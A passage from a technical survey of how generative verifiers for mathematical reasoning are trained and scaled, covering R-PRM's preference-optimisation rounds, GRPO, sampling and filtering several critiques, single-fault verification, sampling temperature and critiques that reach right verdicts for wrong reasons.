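
She et al. trained R-PRM for one pass over about 269,000 preference pairs, at a tenth of the learning rate they used for fine-tuning. Its average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 65.2 to 70.4.

The first round of preference optimisation appears to have reused the teacher's critiques, including wrong ones that the label-match filter had discarded. The researchers report that they drew both the fine-tuning examples and the preference data from the teacher's four critiques of each case. In the first version of the paper, they also wrote that preference optimisation needed no "additional data generation". However, they call this stage "self-evolution", which suggests that the small verifier wrote the critiques in the pairs.

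They also say that the stage needs no additional annotated data. This is true, but the stage still depends on human labels, because the PRM800K labels that filtered the seed critiques are used again to determine which critique in each pair is right. A developer without step labels could not build these pairs.

The improvement from DPO was smaller on PRMBench, the test of planted errors, where the overall score rose from 64.9 to 66.8. The average for soundness, which includes contradictions between steps and false statements of fact, rose from 66.4 to 71.2, but the score for detecting circular reasoning fell from 64.7 to 58.2.

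### How much of the gain is strictness

The first round of DPO causes a large change in how R-PRM judges, which the F1 score does not show. The table gives R-PRM's results on each part of ProcessBench before and after that round.

| Part | Error detection rate | Acceptance rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.2 → 72.0 | 92.7 → 91.7 | 77.2 → 80.7 |
| MATH | 60.3 → 71.2 | 88.2 → 83.5 | 71.6 → 76.9 |
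| OlympiadBench | 48.6 → 60.2 | 77.3 → 67.8 | 59.6 → 63.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 40.1 → 55.5 | 75.5 → 65.6 | 52.3 → 60.1 |
| Average | 53.8 → 64.7 | 83.4 → 77.2 | 65.2 → 70.4 |

After DPO, R-PRM found many more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the share of correct solutions it rejected rose from about a quarter to about a third. Part of the change therefore came from the verifier becoming stricter rather than better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

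Greater strictness can raise F1 by itself, because R-PRM started out much better at accepting than at detecting, and a harmonic mean is higher, for a given average, when the two rates are closer together. On OlympiadBench, its acceptance rate fell by 9.5 points. If its detection rate had risen by the same amount, F1 would have gone from 59.6 to about 62.6, which is 3.0 of the 4.2 points it actually gained. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the fine-tuned verifier could trade acceptance for detection point for point. The result on GSM8K looks more like an improvement in judgement, since the detection rate rose by 5.8 points while the acceptance rate fell by only 1.0.

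A threshold sweep would show whether DPO improved the verifier's judgement or only made it stricter. R-PRM accepts a step when its average probability of "Yes" is above 0.5, and raising that threshold makes it stricter without any training. The test would raise the fine-tuned verifier's threshold until its acceptance rate falls to 77.2%, the average after DPO, and then measure its detection rate. If it also finds about 64.7% of the errors, DPO did no more than a stricter threshold could. If it finds only 58%, the remaining 6.7 points come from better judgement.

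It would be best to compare the two verifiers at many thresholds. On ProcessBench, a very strict verifier can flag a correct step before it reaches the real error. This counts as a miss, so the detection rate may start to fall if the threshold is too high. The comparison also needs several critiques per step, because the probability of "Yes" after a long analysis is usually close to 0 or 1, and only an average over several critiques gives enough values in between.

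She et al. varied the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, but they compared R-PRM after DPO with the discriminative verifier trained on PRM800K and left out the fine-tuned R-PRM before DPO. Their results still show that strictness can matter a lot. On OlympiadBench, choosing the best threshold instead of 0.5 raised the discriminative verifier's F1 from 50.7 to 58.2, but R-PRM's only from 63.8 to 64.0. R-PRM's lead shrank from 13.1 points to 5.8, so more than half of it came from the discriminative verifier being too lenient at the standard threshold. On MATH, the lead shrank less, from 14.3 points to 10.0. The best thresholds were chosen on the test data itself, which slightly inflates both verifiers' scores.

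Whether strictness is a problem depends on how developers use the verifier. If it only ranks several answers to the same question, lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. If it decides which solutions to accept, rejecting a third of the correct ones is a serious problem, especially when most solutions are correct.

### Pairs from the verifier itself

After the first round, She and colleagues had R-PRM write its own critiques of PRM800K steps and built a new set of about 30,000 pairs. One pass over these raised the average F1 to 72.6. They then repeated the process with the improved verifier and reached 74.1.

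| Version of R-PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 77.2 | 71.6 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 65.2 |
| First round of DPO | 80.7 | 76.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Second round | 81.9 | 78.8 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 72.6 |
| Third round | 82.0 | 80.1 | 70.1 | 64.1 | 74.1 |

Each round gained less than the one before, and the third hardly helped on GSM8K. But the second round gained 2.2 points from 30,000 pairs, while the first gained 5.2 from 269,000, so the gain per pair was nearly four times as large in the second round. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two rounds started from different models. The results also don't show whether the verifier kept getting stricter, because they include only F1 and not the two rates used to calculate it.

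The verifier's own pairs are likely to be more useful because their wrong critiques are mistakes it actually makes, and the matching right critiques show that it can also judge the same steps correctly. A wrong critique from the teacher may be one the verifier would never write, in which case making it less likely changes little. However, the teacher's pairs cost almost nothing extra once the developer has paid for the seed critiques, whereas the verifier has to write new critiques for each round. As the verifier improves, its critiques of a step also agree more often, so it has to judge more steps to produce the same number of pairs.

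Mahan and colleagues found some evidence for this in experiments with supervised fine-tuning. When they trained their small judge on explanations written by GPT-4, it scored 62.9% on new comparisons from the same source as the training data and 69.6% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. After two more rounds of training on correct explanations that it wrote itself, it scored 71.7% and 78.3%. They suspect that a model can learn to imitate unfamiliar text on the training questions but writes something different on new kinds of question.

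More rounds did not always help. When the first explanations came from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family as the judge, the score on RewardBench fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the next two rounds. The score on familiar comparisons fell by less than a point, so testing only on those would have missed nearly all of the decline. These rounds used no rejected explanations, so DPO might have behaved differently.

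As a safeguard, R-PRM still used human labels in its later rounds to decide which critiques were right. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did without labels in the later rounds. Their model solves a mathematics problem one step at a time. Each time, it writes six possible next steps, compares them in pairs and counts how many comparisons each one wins. The best and worst then become a DPO pair. These pairs train the model to write better steps, so the experiment mainly tests a policy model that also judges its own steps.

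Over three rounds of DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7%, and the 72-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With an older method, in which the model judges whole answers instead of single steps, the larger model rose from 57.1% to 58.7% in the first round but ended at 55.8%. Judging single steps seems to have given the model more reliable preference pairs. But a model that labels its own training data can still reinforce its mistakes.

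### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Developers can reward the verifier directly for each right verdict instead of building pairs in advance. Most recent work does this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The verifier writes a group of critiques of the same case, and each gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one. A critique's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

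Suppose six of eight critiques are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right critique has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. The rarer outcome gets the larger adjustment. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the verifier learns nothing from the case, which would also give no pair for DPO. Some developers use rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same after dividing by the standard deviation.

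Qin and colleagues show that the learning signal in GRPO is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the verifier's verdict is right. The signal is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.22 when p is 95%, so training concentrates on cases that the verifier gets right about half the time. The main practical difference from DPO on a fixed set of pairs is that the verifier writes new critiques throughout training, so the rewards always apply to its current mistakes.

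*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes verifiers trained in this way without any seed critiques. They compare two answers, write out their reasoning and choose one, receiving a reward of 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. They were trained on about 420,000 pairs of answers and compared with judges that used the same base models and data but chose without reasoning. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 90.0% and its counterpart 79.5%, while the 32-billion-parameter verifier scored 98.3% and its counterpart 90.9%. The overall leads were much smaller, at 2.0 and 0.8 points, and the smaller verifier did worse than its counterpart on safety questions. The base models were R1-Qwen models, which could already reason at length. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning can work without seed critiques when the model already knows how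 to reason, but they are little evidence about models that do not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, used both methods on ordinary models. They first fine-tuned the models on about 8,700 critiques from stronger models such as OpenAI's o3, a stage they call distillation. They then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They added this second stage because, they say, distilled models often overfit to patterns in the teacher's text and generalise poorly.

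For their 32-billion-parameter model, the average score on three tests of reward models was 79.2 after distillation and 81.2 after reinforcement learning. The second stage also used far more data, but the gain probably came from the reinforcement learning itself. When they fine-tuned the distilled model on the full data with only the verdicts as targets, the average fell from 79.2 to 77.8. This fits their explanation about overfitting but doesn't prove it.

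Distilling the model before reinforcement learning improved its final accuracy only slightly. Reinforcement learning alone, with the same detailed prompt, raised its RewardBench score from 85.8 to 90.8, and distilling first raised it to 91.4. Distillation had a clearer effect on stability. When Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model without it, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training, whereas the distilled model improved steadily. Given two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the model without distillation preferred a tidy list that contained doubtful symptoms, while the distilled model gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer.

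Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose the better of two short stories and measured how often it agreed with a larger judge.

| Training | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own right critiques | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuning on a 32-billion-parameter model's critiques | 64.7% |
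| GRPO on the verdict | 83.2% |

The first two rows match what Mahan and colleagues found, since fine-tuning a judge on its own right critiques again had almost no effect. GRPO leads by a very large margin, but the comparison has no DPO row and concerns taste in fiction. There a judge has to learn someone else's preferences, and long reasoning from a general model may not help much with that. Agreement with the larger judge is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because that judge matched readers' votes only 79% of the time.

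Results on ProcessBench are consistent with this. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that TIPS, the method from the previous section that rewards only the prediction about the whole solution, raised the F1 of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2, using only 3,200 solutions with labels for the final answer. R-PRM used far more labels and reached 74.1 after three rounds of DPO. However, it started from an older model that had not learned to reason at length, so the 11-point difference does not measure the advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO.

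Qin and colleagues used both methods to train judges that pick a working program from several candidates. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained with DPO succeeded on 81.7% of problems, and a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO succeeded on 83.4%. However, the models came from different generations, and the gap amounts to about two of the 131 test problems. None of these experiments trains the same verifier with both methods on the same labels. The evidence clearly favours GRPO over fine-tuning alone, but its advantage over repeated rounds of DPO is still uncertain.

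Reinforcement learning also takes more compute. Fine-tuning a reasoning judge takes 160 to 240 GPU-hours and training one with GRPO takes 640 to 1,280, calculated from the figures in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) and excluding the teacher's critiques. DPO on existing pairs should be closer to fine-tuning, because the verifier doesn't generate text during training. A developer who already has several critiques per step from a teacher can therefore use a first round of DPO to get more from them with little compute. Reinforcement learning makes more sense when the base model can already reason at length and the developer has few labels but plenty of compute.

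Both methods reward a critique for its verdict alone, which can harm the reasoning. In one experiment from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge's final choices improved during reinforcement learning while its assessments on individual criteria became much less accurate.

The most accurate verifier is not always the best one for training a policy model. Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train models to write stories, and compared GRPO judges with judges fine-tuned to give a verdict without reasoning. The GRPO judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges without reasoning produced the better writer, according to the larger judge. The two groups differed in both training method and output, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Some GRPO checkpoints from partway through training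 also produced better writers than the more accurate final ones.

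## Sampling several critiques per judgement

A trained verifier can judge a step more accurately, with no further training, if it writes several critiques and combines them. She and colleagues sample K critiques of each step. For each one, they take the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the verdict and scale them to add up to 1. The score of step i is the average probability of "Yes":

Rᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ P(Jₖ = "Yes" | Q, s₁, …, sᵢ, Aₖ)

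Here k runs from 1 to K, Q is the problem, s₁ to sᵢ are the steps so far, Aₖ is the analysis in critique k, and Jₖ is its verdict. If three critiques give 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is their average, 0.7, and R-PRM accepts the step because the score is above 0.5.

A majority vote would also accept this step, by two to one. But a step with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 would pass a majority vote and be rejected by R-PRM, because the average is 0.42. Averaging gives more weight to confident critiques. A discriminative verifier cannot use either rule, because it gives the same step the same score every time.

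### Gains and running time

The table shows R-PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench for different values of K, and the average time per solution on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| K | F1 after first round of DPO | F1 after third round | Time, third-round model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 0.18 s |
| 2 | 62.8 | 69.8 | 0.39 s |
| 4 | 67.6 | 72.3 | 0.52 s |
| 8 | 69.7 | 74.0 | 0.83 s |
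| 10 | 70.4 | 74.1 | 1.08 s |
| 16 | 70.8 | – | – |
| 32 | 71.7 | – | – |

Sampling 32 critiques instead of one raised the first-round model's F1 by about ten points on GSM8K, MATH and Omni-MATH, and by twelve on OlympiadBench. The first eight critiques brought 8.4 of the 10.4 points.

These gains are large partly because a solution has many steps. If a single critique wrongly rejects a correct step 3% of the time, a correct ten-step solution passes only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). With a majority vote among three independent critiques, the error rate per correct step falls to about 0.26%, and the solution passes 97% of the time. Real critiques are not independent, so the improvement is smaller in practice, but any reduction in random errors still compounds across the steps.

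The first-round model gained little from its second critique and much more from the next two. When two confident critiques disagree, their average is close to 0.5, so the verdict is almost random. If each critique is right with probability p and ties are broken at random, a vote between two is right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as one critique. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because the third-round model gained 3.9 points from its second critique. Its probabilities may have helped to settle disagreements correctly.

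Running time grew more slowly than K, with ten critiques taking six times as long as one. Such short times are plausible only if the processor works on many critiques at once, so a developer who needs a single solution judged immediately should expect a longer wait. She and her colleagues recommend K = 4 as a compromise, though they use K = 10 for most of their results. They estimate that in reinforcement learning with 128 problems and eight answers to each, scoring all 1,024 answers on eight processors would take about 67 seconds with K = 4 and 23 seconds with K = 1. They consider this acceptable, but the delay recurs at every update in a training run.

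More training can replace a lot of sampling. After the third round of DPO, R-PRM scored 72.3 with four critiques, while the first-round model scored 71.7 with 32. A developer does the extra training once but has to generate extra critiques for every judgement, so training is the better choice for a verifier that will be used heavily.

### Where the headline gain comes from

R-PRM's main result is an F1 of 70.4 when it averages ten critiques per step, 13.9 points above the 56.5 of the discriminative verifier trained on PRM800K's labels. With one critique per step, R-PRM's F1 is 61.3. Averaging ten critiques therefore accounts for 9.1 points of the lead, or about two thirds. The other 4.8 points come from learning from critiques and preference pairs, and from writing an analysis before the verdict.

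Even the 4.8 points may overstate the advantage of a single critique. With the best threshold instead of the standard one, the discriminative verifier's F1 is 66.9 on MATH and 58.2 on OlympiadBench, while one R-PRM critique at the standard threshold gets 67.4 and 54.6. A developer who has compute for only one critique per step might do about as well with a discriminative verifier and a carefully chosen threshold.

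Averaging may also account for the model's lead over the discriminative verifier after the first stage of training. The fine-tuned model, before any DPO, had an F1 of 65.2 with ten critiques. If averaging helped that model as much as it helped the later one, its F1 with a single critique would be about 56, no better than the discriminative verifier's.

The 9.1 points are still real, and R-PRM can gain them only because its critiques can differ from one another. But sampling several critiques takes computation that the discriminative verifier does not use. A fairer comparison would be between R-PRM and the average score of several separately trained discriminative verifiers, which would need more computation to train but very little to run.

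GenPRM, the verifier that checks its analysis by running code, gained only 5.3 points from using eight critiques instead of one, perhaps because its single critiques were already more reliable.

### Why the gains level off

Sampling removes errors that vary from one critique to the next, but not errors that most critiques share. Suppose each critique is right 80% of the time on four fifths of cases and 30% of the time on the rest, where the verifier has a blind spot. One critique is then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote is right when critiques of the same case are otherwise independent. For comparison, the last column assumes each critique has a 70% chance of being right on every case.

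| Critiques | Easier four fifths | Harder fifth | All cases | If every case were at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% | 83.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% | 90.1% |

Sampling nine critiques brings accuracy to about 80%, not 90%, and sampling more would not help. As K grows, the majority vote becomes right on nearly all the easier cases and wrong on nearly all the harder ones, so accuracy settles at 80%, the share of cases on which most critiques are right. Voting lowers accuracy on the harder fifth of cases, because the majority overrules the 30% of critiques that are right.

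*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025) found a similar limit in a test where models choose the better of two answers about a video. It compared R1-Reward, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it came from. Raising the number of judgements from one to nine increased R1-Reward's accuracy by 14.3 points and the general model's by 5.5. But with up to 21 judgements, both approached about the same maximum. R1-Reward therefore probably gained more because its single judgements were less consistent, not because it was better at judging the hard cases.

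A developer can estimate this limit before using a large K by sampling a few dozen critiques for each case in a labelled set. The share of cases in which most critiques are right is close to the accuracy that voting can achieve. If that share is too low, the developer needs to train the verifier better or combine its critiques differently.

### Clustered scores and spreading errors

Khalifa and colleagues list overconfidence among the main limitations of generative verifiers, which give probabilities of "Yes" close to 0 or 1. The average of K such probabilities is nearly the share of critiques that end in "Yes", so four critiques can give only about five different scores. Five scores are enough to accept or reject a step, but they leave many ties when the verifier ranks similar solutions.

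The average is also a poor estimate of the chance that a step is correct. In the worked example, a flawed step from the harder fifth would score about 0.7, because 70% of critiques would give it a "Yes", while a correct step from the easier group would score about 0.8. A high score mainly shows that the verifier reaches the same verdict repeatedly. To use the scores as probabilities, a developer would have to calibrate them against labels.

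A single verdict can also leave out doubts expressed in the analysis. In one of Khalifa and colleagues' examples, a 14-billion-parameter model without verifier training judges a five-step geometry solution. Its analysis expresses doubt about one step, describes the next as "a bit hand-wavy" and expresses some doubt about the last. The model accepts the solution "with some reservations", but its final verdict is only "yes".

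A verifier's mistake about one step can affect its verdicts on later ones. ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues' verifier, checks a whole solution in one critique, so it writes each verdict with the earlier ones in its context. After ThinkPRM judged a step incorrect, it was more likely to judge the following steps incorrect too, a problem the researchers call step label interference.

R-PRM writes a separate critique for each step, so an earlier verdict cannot influence a later one in this way. With K = 4, a ten-step solution requires 40 critiques, whereas ThinkPRM would write four longer ones. Sampling several critiques can reduce this influence when they go wrong at different steps. If most of them wrongly reject the same early step, the error carries over to later verdicts and averaging does not remove it.

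### Asking the verifier to check again

A developer can also make one critique longer instead of sampling several. Khalifa and colleagues did this by adding a phrase after ThinkPRM had finished, to make it recheck its work. They used up to four rounds, with "Let me double check" before the second, "Let's verify again" before the third and "Did I miss something?" before the fourth. The phrases had to differ because the model tended to repeat its previous round when given the same phrase twice.

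On 200 problems from the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, ThinkPRM's accuracy improved as it checked for longer, whereas the same base model without the verifier training got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. The benefit of longer checking therefore depends on whether the model can use the extra rounds to find mistakes, and the thousand training critiques seem to have helped with this. The researchers did not search for the best phrases, and note that results may depend on the wording.

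They then compared longer checking with parallel sampling, giving both the same number of tokens. The verifier had to choose among several answers to MATH problems, using either two or four parallel critiques or the same number of rounds of checking. The two methods performed about equally, though parallel sampling did slightly better when there were eight answers to choose from. Here too, the benefit of sampling levelled off early, and eight critiques were hardly better than four.

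Because the two methods are so close in accuracy, parallel sampling has the advantage of speed: separate critiques can run at the same time, whereas each new round has to wait for the previous one. A new round also starts from text that may contain a mistake, which the model may repeat. However, a new round lets the model revisit a doubt it has already raised, which a fresh critique cannot do. Extra rounds make most sense for a few hard cases when the model often notices its own mistakes. Parallel sampling is more practical in training, where thousands of answers need scores.

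### Filtering critiques before the vote

Many questions have no known right answer, and a judge must first decide what makes an answer good. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a verifier for such questions, DeepSeek-GRM, on a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. It first writes principles for judging the answers to a particular question. It then critiques the answers by those principles and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. With K critiques, the final score of answer i is the sum

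Sᵢ = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₖ,

with one term for each of the K critiques. Eight critiques allow totals from 8 to 80, so ties are less common than with a single score. Each critique has its own principles, which lets the sum combine different views of what matters. The researchers also shuffle the answers before each critique, because a judge may favour an answer for its position in the list.

Some critiques will still rest on poor principles. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second, discriminative model to predict whether a critique ranks the best answer first. They kept the half of the critiques that this filter model rated highest and added up only the scores those critiques gave. The table gives the average over four sets of reward model test results.

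| Critiques | Sum of all scores | Sum after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Eight filtered critiques did better than 32 unfiltered ones. A filter can overcome the limit on voting because it does not have to follow the majority. If only three of ten critiques are right, a vote fails, but if the filter removes five of the seven wrong ones, the right critiques win by three to two. Even keeping only the top-rated critique out of 32 gave 71.5, slightly more than the sum of all 32. However, the filter model can also miss some kinds of error, and a developer needs labelled comparisons to train it.

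Sampling also made up for a smaller model. On RewardBench, 32 critiques from the 27-billion-parameter verifier roughly matched a single critique from a 671-billion-parameter verifier that the researchers had trained in a similar way. With the filter, eight critiques were enough to beat the larger model's single critique.

The results were less favourable on questions with checkable answers, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 60.4 with 32 critiques and 63.2 when the filter was added. A discriminative verifier built on the same base model scored 66.7 without sampling. Writing new principles for each critique therefore seems most useful for open-ended requests, where people can reasonably disagree about the criteria. The criteria for a step in a proof hardly change, so a developer gains more from critiques that check the work in different ways.

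Liu and colleagues also found some support for averaging probabilities, as R-PRM does, instead of counting verdicts. Eight votes raised the score of an ordinary judge on the same base model by 0.6 points. Weighting each vote by the probability of its verdict increased the gain to 1.1 points. The differences are small, but a developer who runs the model directly can get the probabilities without extra computation.

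### Rejecting a solution on a single fault

Majority voting works badly when errors are hard to find, because most critiques may miss the same one. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any one of n checks finds a serious fault. If each check independently catches an error with probability d and passes a correct proof with probability a, then

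error detection rate = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ and acceptance rate = aⁿ.

Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding a particular error. A majority vote among nine checks finds it only 9.9% of the time, as in the harder fifth of the worked example. A single-fault rule, which rejects a proof if any check finds a fault, catches it 96% of the time. But this rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each check passes a correct proof 95% of the time, all nine pass it only 63% of the time. If each passes it 99% of the time, all nine do so 91% of the time. The rule therefore requires a verifier that very rarely invents faults.

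Huang and colleagues tested the single-fault rule on 300 proofs of olympiad problems graded by human experts, counting a proof as correct only if it had full marks. They measured F1, which here combines the acceptance rate with the share of flawed proofs that the verifier rejects, whether or not it finds the first error. As the number of checks increased, F1 kept improving under the single-fault rule but hardly changed under majority voting.

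Their best version, progressive verification, checks the whole proof, then each half and then each quarter, always with the full proof as context. It stops as soon as a check finds a fault, so proofs with obvious errors need few checks. The table compares it with a single check and with 12 checks of the whole proof. The version shown uses at most these three levels, and therefore at most seven checks. The token counts include the text the model reads, weighted less because it is cheaper.

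| Model and method | F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 checks | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

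With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, progressive verification performed nearly as well as 12 full checks while using a fifth of the compute. It was also more efficient than having the model reason for longer in a single check. Compared with one check, it raised the share of flawed proofs that the model rejected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs that it accepted from 92% to 86%.

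Some of that fall may reflect mistakes in the human grades. Huang and colleagues read samples of the proofs graders had passed but progressive verification had rejected. They sorted the faults each model had reported into critical errors, minor errors and nonsense.

| Model | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
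| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The three stronger models usually found real faults, though only about half of those found by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were critical. Almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's objections were nonsense, even though its F1 had improved the most. The samples are small, and the reviewers also designed the method, so a separate panel might classify some cases differently. But the difference between the strong models and the weak one is too large for that alone to explain.

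The researchers also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its own solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 13 of 42 points without verification, 17 with 12 full checks per round and 22 with progressive verification. Four of the five points separating the last two scores came from one problem, so the result is weak evidence about which form of checking is better.

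A single-fault rule suits a strong verifier that has to approve a proof, especially when accepting a flawed one would do serious harm. It suits R-PRM poorly, because R-PRM already rejects about a third of correct Omni-MATH solutions after its first round of DPO. R-PRM applies a similar rule across steps, rejecting a solution if even one step has a low average, but averaging the critiques of each step prevents a single false alarm from deciding the result. A single-fault rule also works poorly for ranking several answers, because every answer either passes or fails. When choosing among answers, a developer can also use the compute to generate more of them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that with a poor judge this helps only up to a point.

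### Sampling temperature

All of these methods need varied critiques, and the sampling temperature T controls how much the critiques vary. The model raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.999 and 0.001 at T = 0.2. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so all K critiques are the same.

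Sampling several judgements can seem useless when the temperature is low. An earlier test of judges for questions about images found that repeated judgements did not improve general models' results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test's temperature of 0.2, together with a setting that excluded most of the less likely tokens. In their own test on videos, at a temperature of 1.0, repeated judgements helped every kind of judge except discriminative ones. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose by 10.6 points when it made nine judgements instead of one.

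But a high temperature makes each critique less reliable. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a judge for images and video, did worse with repeated judgements at a temperature of 1.0 than with one greedy judgement. At 0.5, nine judgements did slightly better than the greedy one. The other studies used 0.5 for DeepSeek-GRM, 0.6 for ThinkPRM and 1.0 for pessimistic verification. A higher temperature is easier to justify under a single-fault rule, which needs only one check to find the error, than under a vote, which needs most checks to be right.

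The choice of baseline can also exaggerate the benefit of sampling. DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.9 with one critique sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and 69.9 with one greedy critique, which takes no more compute. Summing 32 critiques raised the score to 71.0, a gain of 3.1 points over the single sampled critique but only 1.1 over the greedy one. With the filter, the gain over the greedy critique was 2.9 points. R-PRM's gain may be exaggerated in the same way, because its score of 61.3 at K = 1 comes from a sampled critique. If a greedy critique would score higher, averaging contributes less than 9.1 points to R-PRM's lead.

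## Right verdicts reached for wrong reasons

The label-match filter checks only the verdict, so it can keep a teacher's critique that rejects a flawed step for a fault that isn't there. In the cosine problem, the third step uses a false identity to turn 208° into −28°. Suppose a critique misses this and objects instead that the angle can't be negative because n must lie between 0 and 180. Negative angles are legitimate in the middle of a solution, but the filter keeps the critique because its verdict, "No", matches the label, "wrong". A verifier that learned this objection might reject a correct solution that subtracts 360° from 208° to get −152° and drops the minus sign to reach 152°.

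A larger share of the surviving critiques cite invented faults when the real fault is hard to find. Suppose the teacher judges a flawed step whose fault is easy to find, and answers "No" because of the real fault 40% of the time and because of an invented one 10% of the time. The filter keeps both kinds of critique, so 20% of the survivors are unsound. On a step whose fault is hard to find, the teacher finds the real fault only 10% of the time and still invents one 10% of the time, so half of the survivors are unsound.

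Sampling more critiques per step slightly raises the share of surviving critiques that are unsound. Suppose the teacher critiques 500 easy and 500 hard flawed steps. With one critique of each, 350 critiques survive, and 100 of them (29%) are unsound. If the teacher gets up to four independent attempts at each step and the developer keeps one critique that passes, about 764 survive, and 241 of them (32%) are unsound. The share rises because the extra attempts add proportionally more critiques of hard steps, which are more often unsound.

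A "Yes" can also be unsound, for example when the teacher approves a correct step without checking it. This is harder to notice because the critique contains no false claim of an error to check.

### How often the reasons are wrong

Models that solve problems also reach right answers by bad reasoning more often when the problems are hard, as the opening section showed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found this even in a model trained only on valid reasoning. On synthetic grade-school problems, its reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers when the problems took 15 operations, 7.5% when they took 20 and 31.6% when they took 23.

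A judge can reach the right result by luck more easily than a solver can, because it has only two verdicts to choose from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two tasks in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. When models solved MATH problems, they almost never gave a correct answer with invalid reasoning. When models chose the better of two answers to a request, their critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter verifier from the RM-R1 series. Judging a step is a mathematical task, but it also means choosing between two verdicts, so in this respect it is more like comparing answers than solving problems.

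Some direct evidence comes from mathematics. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found critiques in which the model identified the same wrong step as the human experts without understanding the mistake. In one critique, the model correctly placed the first error in the second step of a solution to a handshake problem, but then gave the corrected answer as 22 instead of 12.

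They therefore gave credit for finding an error only if the critique also led to a valid solution. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an F1 of 50.9 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, compared with 61.8 when calculated from the ordinary detection and acceptance rates given in the opening section. The two tests used different prompts, so unsound critiques may not explain the whole drop. On the other hand, the stricter test was more lenient about location, also accepting the step just before or after the one the experts had marked.

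### Comparing a verifier's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the human experts' reasons a model finds when it chooses between two answers. The reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare answers and explain their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations into points that each cover one specific problem, and dropped vague remarks such as "Response 1 is better". The test has 1,000 comparisons, with an average of 4.4 points each.

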